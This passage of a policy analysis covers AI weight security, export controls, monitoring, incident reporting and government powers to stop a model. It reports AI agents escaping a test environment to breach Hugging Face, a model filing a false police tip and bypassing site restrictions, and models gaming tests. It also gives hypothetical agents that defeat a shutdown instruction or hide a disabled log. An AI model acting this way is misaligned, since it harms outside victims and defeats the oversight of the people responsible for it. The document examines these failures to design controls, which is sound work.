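Nine days is long enough for a security team to notice and cut the connection, while two hours in the middle of the night may not be. But the third and fourth rows show that a limit can easily be less strict than it looks. Storing each weight with fewer digits shrinks the file, and a thief may accept the loss of quality this usually causes. If ten sites each hold a full copy, the thief can take a different tenth from each. The limit should therefore apply to the total for all sites, which is another reason to keep the inventory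 accurate.

The limit also restricts legitimate traffic. Models write in word fragments. If each fragment takes four bytes and each reply arrives at 50 fragments per second, one reply needs 1,600 bits per second. A 10-megabit-per-second connection can then carry at most 6,250 replies at once, and fewer after transmission overhead. A service with a million simultaneous replies needs at least 1.6 gigabits per second, enough for a thief to remove the file in about 83 minutes. For a popular service, the limit therefore delays a thief only briefly unless software at the boundary also checks that outgoing data looks like ordinary replies. The limit works much better for a model that a firm uses only for internal research.

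Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before a reply leaves the enclave. They would build the limit into hardware so that an intruder could not lift it by changing a setting. Encrypted physical drives would carry larger transfers between sites. They acknowledge that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible, since the sites have to exchange large amounts of data throughout. They offer exchanging drives daily only as a speculative workaround.

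Anthropic had a preliminary version of these limits in place in May 2025 and described it as experimental. It expected the limits to become tight enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. One early benefit was that engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

A regulator could base the limit on detection time, because a fixed number of megabits per second would become wrong as models changed size. The rule might require that copying the smallest usable version take at least three times as long as the operator's tested time to detect and block a transfer. An operator that needs 24 hours would have to make the copy take at least 72, and one that detects theft sooner could use a faster connection. With a 72-hour minimum, the total transfer rate could be no more than about 31 megabits per second for a 1-terabyte file, and less than 8 for a version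 a quarter of that size.

### Detecting copying and deleting old copies

Detection starts with comparing logs. Every read of the weights should match an approved request, and every large transfer should match a new entry in the inventory. Anthropic also uses automated alerts for unusual activity and honeypots, which are decoys that no employee has a reason to touch. Thiergart and colleagues base their draft on security controls that call for regular tests in which staff try to get data out. Such a test, run with a dummy file the size of the weights, would measure the detection time for the rule above. Alerts need to cover the model as well as people, since the draft counts a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. The draft does not yet include defences specific to that threat.

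When a firm retires a model, it has to delete every copy in the inventory, including automatic backups. Encrypting each copy under its own key makes this easier, because destroying the key makes the copy unreadable even if the firm has lost track of it. However, any copies made after decryption remain readable. The firm may want to keep one older version in case a newer one fails, and that copy stays in the inventory under the same restrictions. Proving deletion to an outsider is a separate problem that belongs with the other evidence of compliance.

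### How export law follows an item

When a developer gives another firm a copy of the weights, the developer's security no longer protects that copy, but obligations under export law can continue. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these apply to US-origin items anywhere in the world, with exceptions for some material such as published software.

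Suppose that BIS requires licences for a particular set of weights, and that a Californian developer supplies them to a company in Germany. Each of the following events may then need permission:

- The developer sends the file to Germany. This is an *export*.
- The German company sends it on to Singapore. This is a *re-export*, and the German company needs the permission.
- The German company gives the file to another firm in Germany, or starts using it for a different purpose. This is an *in-country transfer*, even if the file stays on the same machine.
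- The developer shows the weights to an engineer in California who is an Indian citizen without permanent residence in the United States. This is a *deemed export* to India, because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as sending it to that person's country.
- Someone knowingly hands over a password that would release the weights to a person who may not have them. This needs the same permission as handing over the weights.

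Whether BIS requires a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the end use. The rules also require paperwork that a custody duty could copy. One route lets a foreign company show controlled technology to staff from third countries, but the company must screen them for ties to countries under a US arms embargo, keep the screening records for at least five years and give them to BIS on request. BIS can also check after shipment that an item is where it should be. Arms suppliers have developed this method much further.

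The in-country transfer is the most useful export-control concept for AI. A model that a firm bought to answer customers' questions may become dangerous when the firm connects it to a power grid, but an inventory that records only locations would not show the change. A duty of custody should therefore require holders to report new uses as well as new copies.

BIS also does not treat storing unclassified technology or software abroad as an export if end-to-end encryption protects it to a specified standard, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and the owner does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. Because this rule in effect depends on who holds the key, it would suit backups of the weights, but not inference servers, which need the key to run the model.

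BIS controls software licence keys, including renewal keys, in the same way as the software they unlock. If it imposes an export licence requirement after the original sale, for instance because the customer has been added to a list of restricted parties, the supplier needs permission for every later key. If a model stopped working unless the developer renewed its authorisation, the same rule would let a government end the use of a copy abroad without getting the file back. This would work only if the developer had built in the expiry before delivery and the customer could not remove it.

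Export law, however, provides no technical means of control. A licence sets out what the German company may do with the file, but it doesn't prevent the company from making another copy or alert anyone when it does. An inspector who finds the authorised copy of a model can't tell from that whether anyone else has one, whereas a controlled machine can be in only one place at a time, so finding it shows that nobody else has it.

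### US controls on weights since January 2025

The United States issued an export control specifically on model weights, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS published on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could send weights to most destinations without a licence, but copies stored abroad had to meet strict security conditions.

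For weights produced abroad with controlled US chips, the rule also covered models that someone had trained further or altered by fine-tuning or quantisation (the compression described above). A drafter who wants a custody duty to still apply after someone modifies the model could start from that wording.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The department had only stopped enforcing it, though commentators generally took it to be gone. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit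 agency, found that the control was still legally in effect.

On November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the regulations behind the 2025 rule and replaced them with controls on chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power remotely to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for US-headquartered customers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

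As of December 2026, the United States has no general licence requirement specific to weights. BIS can still impose one on a single company through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a certain transaction now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never one as broad as the letter it sent Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Companies cannot easily plan custody around this power. Any more regular licensing system would also have to address free speech concerns. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build in constitutional protections either way.

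### Is remote access an export?

The June letter barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though ordinary users had never held a copy of the weights. This raised the question of whether a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might control: the weights, the outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but a control on them would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees rather than to ordinary users. Those employees might include people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

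The government has a better argument about the models' outputs. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model that gives a foreign user instructions for building a controlled cyber weapon may be exporting technology. But this justifies blocking only particular answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter named the two models but did not identify any controlled items that their outputs would help someone make. To justify banning all access because of outputs, the government would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about that.

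The government's remaining argument is that access can amount to a release of the model itself. A competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign labs of doing this. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive on more general grounds. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believe a dangerous capability is leaking, the cautious course is to stop the leak first and settle the technical merits afterwards.

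The text of the regulations supports the opposite reading. A release requires an inspection or exchange that reveals technology or source code, and a user of Fable 5 saw neither its weights nor its design. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. As the Harvard essay argues, if the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session one.

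BIS's past practice also weakens the government's case, because its advisory opinions since 2009 have treated cloud services as outside its controls, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, as CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reported. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress at the end of July. The vote suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, but it does not settle whether BIS has it, because legislators may pass a bill to confirm an existing power. The November chip rule avoids this problem by requiring a licence for the chips sent to the data centre, which are plainly exports, and making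 the licence depend on who will use the chips remotely.

Under the current text, the stronger argument is that access is not an export, except where outputs themselves contain controlled technology. Anthropic did not go to court over the question, but one of its customers, the legal software company Legion, sued on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). In the meantime, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If a duty depends on who the user is, a developer would need to have that information before an order arrives.

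China's commerce ministry took a more explicit position in a draft list of October 16, 2026, which proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies. China already had a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

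Under the draft, a Chinese developer could apparently serve a restricted model to a customer in Brazil from a data centre in China without a licence, but would need one to put the model in a data centre in Brazil. That distinction suits a duty of custody, which concerns where the copies are. It would not have helped US officials in June 2026, who wanted to stop people from using a model whose weights had stayed on authorised servers. A statute meant to cover both situations should regulate possession and access separately, and specify which of the two an order restricts.

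## Monitoring closely enough to know when to act

An accurate inventory shows where each copy of a model is, but not what people or agents are doing with it. The responsible firm also has to monitor the model in use and keep records detailed enough for someone to work out later what happened, which model did it and on whose instructions. Two incidents from July 2026 show how long this can take even when a developer runs its own model.

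### What to record

| Record | What it establishes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs and any intermediate reasoning the model writes | What the user asked for and how the model responded | Staff cannot tell a customer's misuse from a fault in the model |
| Tool calls and their results | What the model did outside the conversation | The agent's own summary is the only account of its actions |
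| Credentials used | Which accounts and permissions the actions relied on | Nobody knows which passwords to cancel or whom to warn |
| Model version, with its safeguards and settings | Which file or filter to change | Staff halt one version while the faulty one keeps running |
| Customer and individual agent | Who or what started the task | The firm can only halt the service for everyone |

The version record needs more detail than a product name. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, by July 23 the company had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. Six days later, it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

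Each agent also needs its own credential. Many of OpenAI's test workloads shared one credential for an internal software server, so the credential alone did not show which agent had made a request. The log should contain an identifier for each credential but never the password, because working passwords would make the log a target for theft.

An agent's activity usually leaves records at several firms. The developer may have the prompt while a bank has the payment record, and matching them is much easier if every tool call carries a task number that both firms store. According to *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026), a business that reaches a model over a network can often log inputs, outputs and tool calls but rarely gets the model's internal traces. A duty to keep complete records therefore has to bind the firm hosting the model as well as the business using it.

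### How much to keep, and who reviews it

A large cloud company could store every prompt and reply, but reviewing them all would be much harder. At the rate assumed in the traffic example above, a service producing a million simultaneous replies generates about 17 terabytes of text a day, or roughly 3 petabytes in six months, not counting prompts.

One option is to review a random sample. If a firm reviews a fraction *s* of sessions and a problem occurs in *k* of them, its chance of seeing the problem at least once is

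$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If the firm reviews a random 1 percent of sessions, it has a 95 percent chance of noticing a problem that occurs in 300 separate sessions, but only a 1 percent chance of noticing one that occurs in a single session. Sampling is good for estimating how often a common fault occurs, and it intrudes on fewer people than reviewing every session, but it is likely to miss a single agent breaking into a single company.

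Automated classifiers can check every session, but they produce false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A classifier that catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, human reviewers would spend about 500 hours a day to find nine dangerous sessions. Firms therefore tend to put a second automated stage between the classifier and the reviewers.

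Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found no other cases as severe as those four. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model reviewing transcripts of related models may share their blind spots.

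Searching old transcripts reveals harm only after it has happened, so actions that are hard to undo have to be checked before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. People are still better placed to judge unfamiliar cases, but having someone approve every tool call would be impractical for most services.

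How long to keep the records depends on how late problems are found. AWS may keep data on Fable 5 for 30 days, far too short a period for the January case, which Anthropic found about seven months later. Even the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for the automatic logs of high-risk systems might not have been enough.

### Privacy and contracts that leave the developer no data

Prompts contain medical histories, legal advice and trade secrets. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a specified purpose. Some customers also have contracts under which nobody stores their prompts at all, such as the zero-retention terms available on Bedrock. A duty to monitor conflicts directly with those contracts, and there are several possible compromises:

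- **Check everything, store only what the classifier flags.** This protects most users, but nobody can search the discarded sessions again after learning what to look for. Anthropic found its January case only because it still had the old transcripts.
- **Store the circumstances without the content.** A record of the account, time, model version and tools used is often enough to trace an event to a model. It may not be enough to explain the event.
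- **Leave the full log with the customer.** This suits isolated networks and banks, which could hand over the relevant part after an incident. A customer that is misusing the model has every reason to lose the log, so the arrangement depends on records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The case for privacy is strongest when a model only produces text for the customer who asked for it, and weaker when an agent acts on other people's systems, because the people affected never agreed to the customer's contract. A reasonable rule might let a zero-retention customer keep its conversations private but require the host to store the circumstances of every session and the full record of every tool call that reaches an outside system. The host could keep those records for a year and allow access only for investigating incidents. Some customers would object even to that and might switch to open-weight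 models on their own machines, where the developer can't see any of their activity.

### Three measures

A regulator can judge monitoring by three measures. *Coverage* is the share of all use that the monitoring reaches. *Time to detect* is the time from the start of an event until a person or automated system flags it. *Time to attribute* is the time from when anyone, including an outside victim, detects the event until the operator identifies the model and task responsible.

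A firm can easily overstate its monitoring coverage by leaving the same activity out of both the monitored total and the overall total. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap. The chats took place on platforms where contractors give feedback on models, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it raised its assessment of its models' risk in February from very low to low. It also concluded that similar undiscovered problems were more likely. The overall total should therefore come from the machines that run the model, since every use of the model takes computing time there.

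Average detection times are also misleading, since they leave out everything the firm never detected. A firm can correct for this by planting harmless, scripted events at random times and measuring how many its monitors catch and how quickly. To test attribution, an assessor could give the operator only what a victim would have, such as a time and a network address, and measure how long it takes to find the session.

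### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's monitoring produced several warnings before the intrusion. Around May 26, 2026, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Another alert on July 5 led to evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, then resumed the tests on July 7, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

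They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI found that they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" through a system that uses language models to sort security signals. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets. Its analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when it would have expected the job to take days, but they could not identify the model behind the attack.

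Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because real attack data looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. A law that requires fast detection should leave investigators a way to use capable models, perhaps through accounts that providers approve in advance.

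OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, an alert about activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure prompted a new investigation. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

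OpenAI identified its agents as the source on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and its investigators had seen an OpenAI server name, but neither company's records alone had been enough to identify the source. The four days in Perez's account run from Hugging Face's public notice to OpenAI's discovery. The delay from Hugging Face's first detection could have been up to a week.

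The clearest failure was that OpenAI had used its system for checking models' written reasoning mainly on internal coding work rather than research tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now runs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI made the estimate knowing what the agents had done. The earlier alerts also suggest that another one might not have led to a halt. Whether an alert leads to a halt depends on who has the authority to act on it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity.

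### The false police tip

Later that month, an Anthropic model caused a much smaller incident that went unnoticed for much longer. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which relies on a local television station's report, states that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) states that the company told the police on October 7.

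Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. A spam filter had prevented any harm to the investigation. If a detective had followed up the tip in July, the police would have had no obvious way of knowing that a model had written it.

| Measure | Hugging Face intrusion | False police tip |
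|---|---|---|
| Coverage | OpenAI's security tool covered the test; its reasoning monitor did not | Anthropic had the log but did not spot the tip at the time |
| Time to detect | Two to five days for Hugging Face; about eight days for OpenAI | 72 days |
| Time to attribute | Four to seven days after Hugging Face detected it | Almost none, because Anthropic found it in its own log |
| From attribution to telling the victim | Same day | Nine days |

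The eight-day figure makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was, because the alert that ended that period concerned OpenAI's own servers, not Hugging Face's. The police tip shows the opposite weakness, since Anthropic's records were good enough to identify the model, but for ten weeks neither staff nor software picked out the relevant entry.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server or got around access restrictions. Some involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency involved and describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web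 access for its internal evaluations. This reduces the danger to outsiders while Anthropic improves its monitoring, but it would not work for a commercial agent that needs the web to do its job.

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and Anthropic admitted that it did not trust one set of Haiku 4.5's test results for this reason (quoted in Willison, 2025). Good behaviour under observation is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Monitoring has to continue in ordinary use. It should draw on the records of the systems a model acts on, such as a bank's ledger or a website's log, because a model that suspects it is being watched can adjust what it writes more easily than it can change another company's records.

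### Reporting deadlines

Several laws set a deadline for reporting an incident once a firm has detected it. Perez notes that American state laws on AI require steps such as reporting and assessment but don't give anyone the power to stop a system.

| Law | Deadline | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 73) | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious infrastructure disruption, breaches of fundamental-rights law |
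| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice, with 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | Serious incidents involving the model |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer by a model |
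| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same as California |

The high-risk deadlines will have little practical effect until the postponed EU rules apply. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nothing published about the Hugging Face intrusion suggests harm on that scale. The deception category might apply, but it requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk and excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, so lawyers could argue whether the exclusion covers an escape from that environment.

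The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before their release, so the unreleased research model that drove most of the intrusion would probably fall outside the reporting duty. The commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which gives regulators a better argument for requiring a report. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured tests, which could keep both the intrusion and the police tip outside its reporting duty. The tip is in any case too minor to meet the European and American definitions above.

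Even if these laws had covered the police tip, a deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to shorten the delay. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the model sent the tip but only nine days after finding it, which would have met a 15-day limit. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. A short reporting deadline can also discourage a firm from looking, because the duty to report begins only when the firm finds something.

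A duty of control should therefore set a separate standard for detection, tested with planted events. It should also require the operator to report any unauthorised action a model takes on an outside system, including during a test. A minor case such as the police tip could go into a monthly summary to the regulator, while a break-in would need a report within 72 hours. The operator should also have to tell the affected organisation promptly in both cases, because the reports in the table go to public authorities, and the victim may be the only one able to check what the model changed.

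## Deciding when to stop a model and who may order it

OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, so a duty of control must also specify who decides whether to stop a model and on what grounds. Perez divides the problem into four questions, which he also applies to older machines.

| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
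| What is it possible to stop? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, in a set order, because an abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a leak | Parts of the system, while effects elsewhere continue |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Developer, deployer and infrastructure firm, each for its own part |
| On what evidence? | A visible hazard | Instrument readings that cross limits set in advance | Largely whatever the firm itself considers sufficient |
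| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Trained operators and officials | Developer, deployer and user each know a part |

Even clear rules on when to stop a model and who may order it do not guarantee that anyone will act. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

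Victorian railways dealt with this by assuming danger by default. Under an 1898 rule book that Perez consulted, a driver whose train set off a small warning charge on the rail had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. An AI operator could adopt a similar rule for serious alerts. The agent would pause automatically, where pausing is safe, and resume only after a named person recorded a reason.

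California's refinery standard offers one way to divide the authority within a firm. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Under a similar rule, an on-call engineer at an AI company could halt a test without having to persuade an executive who needs the results.

### Why harmful systems keep running

Perez's incident study shows how often people lacked the authority to stop an AI system and how often they lacked the technology. He used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database to develop his coding rules, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex coded the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. He settled coding disagreements under a procedure that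 he registered after looking at disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying it to the full set.

Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents (80 percent). In 340 of these, somebody could have. In another 506, a stop was technically available, but nobody had the legal authority to carry it out or compel it. In the remaining 126, the technology to stop the system was missing.

When a system was stopped, an institution had usually made the decision. Of the 241 stops, firms withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Built-in technical cutoffs accounted for the remaining 32.

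The table breaks down those 632 incidents by type of harm and by how autonomously the system acted:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Lacked legal authority | Lacked technology |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| *The same incidents by autonomy:* | | |
| System not agentic | 467 | 71 |
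| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 |

The overall result of 506 to 126 depends heavily on one coding rule. For deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, the coders had to record the missing element as legal, on the ground that victims mainly lacked a right to have it taken down. But no one can reliably screen such content in advance either, so another researcher might have called the gap technical.

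Perez tested the effect by reversing the 78 cases in which this rule had settled a disagreement between the coders, which lowers the legal share from 80 percent to between 68 and 77 percent. That test is too mild, because the coders also applied the rule when they agreed, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all 249 as technical would lower the legal share to 41 percent, and excluding them would lower it to 67 percent. It is therefore safer to say that legal authority was often missing than to say that it was missing in 80 percent of cases.

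The result for agentic systems doesn't depend much on the deepfake rule, but it is based on only 35 incidents. Of the 30 that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. A car's failure to recognise a lorry is a different problem from stopping a hosted agent that its developer can cut off. Perez did not register this breakdown in advance, and the coders agreed less often about autonomy than about what had stopped a system.

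All of the study's findings are somewhat uncertain. The two models' codings of what stopped the system matched in 80 percent of incidents, but their codings of whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60 percent. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents where the models' codings had matched, and changed the coding in five.

Even where legal authority was missing, the study does not establish that it should belong to a government.

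### The emergency power in the AI Kill Switch Act

Besides requiring firms to maintain technical means of stopping their models, H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a firm to use them. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Any of four events qualifies:

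- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the technology that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering safety restrictions without permission or gaining access to its own weights.

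The bill lets the Secretary issue an order only after an incident has happened, although Congressman Ted Lieu, in the sponsors' announcement, describes a power over systems that *can* cause catastrophic harm. This makes the power too narrow for imminent dangers. If officials learned that criminals were about to use a model to attack a hospital network, the Secretary could not issue an order until one of the four events had occurred. The power is also too broad, because only the second event requires a minimum amount of harm, so the Secretary could act after a concealment that hurt nobody.

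An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could require anything from suspending one account to shutting the model down. The rest of the procedure runs as follows:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The firm preserves the weights and operating data, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order. The department then has to verify this. |
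| Within 48 hours of the order | The firm may petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. |
| Within five days of the petition | The Secretary decides. Silence counts as a refusal. |
| Within 60 days of the order | The firm may ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. |

A firm that petitions at the last moment could wait seven days for an answer from the official who issued the order. The firm can apparently go to court sooner, but the bill leaves open whether the court may suspend the order while it hears the case, as appeals courts ordinarily can. Perez also notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service. An order that a firm fails to overturn could therefore last indefinitely, even after the firm has fixed the fault.

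After a hearing, a firm that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is $7.3 billion a year, so a firm with higher annual revenue from the model would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

### Two test cases

Suppose an electricity company uses an agent to balance supply across its network. The agent runs on a hosted model from a developer large enough that the bill covers it. The agent starts disconnecting substations, and when an engineer sends a shutdown instruction, it changes a setting so that the instruction has no effect.

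This is clearly a covered incident, regardless of how much damage the agent caused, because it interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction and subverted a shutdown mechanism. The evidence is good because it comes from the company's control equipment rather than the agent's account. A proportionate order would cut off this agent and any others showing the same fault, without affecting the developer's other customers.

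Even here, the bill would direct part of the order to the wrong party, because it binds the developer while the electricity company holds the passwords that give the agent access to the substations. The bill also gives the developer 15 days to report the incident and doesn't require the electricity company to report it. Perez would extend the power to cover firms that host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools, which would help if the developer refused to act. The engineer and the developer should have cut off the agent long before officials in Washington finished consulting.

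Suppose a coding assistant with 40,000 business customers switches off a log that is slowing its work, and leaves this out of its summary. The affected customer notices the next day and has lost nothing. The developer searches its records and finds the same behaviour in 60 of two million sessions.

A government lawyer could argue that the assistant concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism and altered an operational rule without permission. The developer would answer that the log measured the customer's software, not the assistant, and that an incomplete summary is an error rather than concealment. Both readings are plausible. If the government's reading is right, only the proportionality requirement protects all 40,000 customers from a shutdown.

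Behaviour like this may be common. Perez cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which every frontier model tried to cheat and none reliably acknowledged it. The bill exempts structured tests, but if models behave similarly in ordinary use, every large developer will regularly have covered incidents. The Secretary could then choose which developer to act against.

A better trigger would require that concealment or loss of control create a serious risk of the deaths or damage in the bill's second category. It would also let the Secretary act before the harm occurred if there was strong evidence that it was imminent. The electricity agent would still meet this test. The coding assistant would not, and its developer could instead block it from changing logs and report the fault.

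### The dispute over a government stop power

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) criticizes such powers, arguing that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The essay also cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. This concern explains the pressure for a law, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular alert justifies a shutdown.

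Supporters of stopping a model on incomplete evidence can point to aviation, where regulators have to act before they fully understand a danger. In 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before any finding of cause. But in that case two planes had already crashed and the harm the regulator was trying to prevent was obvious, whereas an AI regulator may have only a disputed test result.

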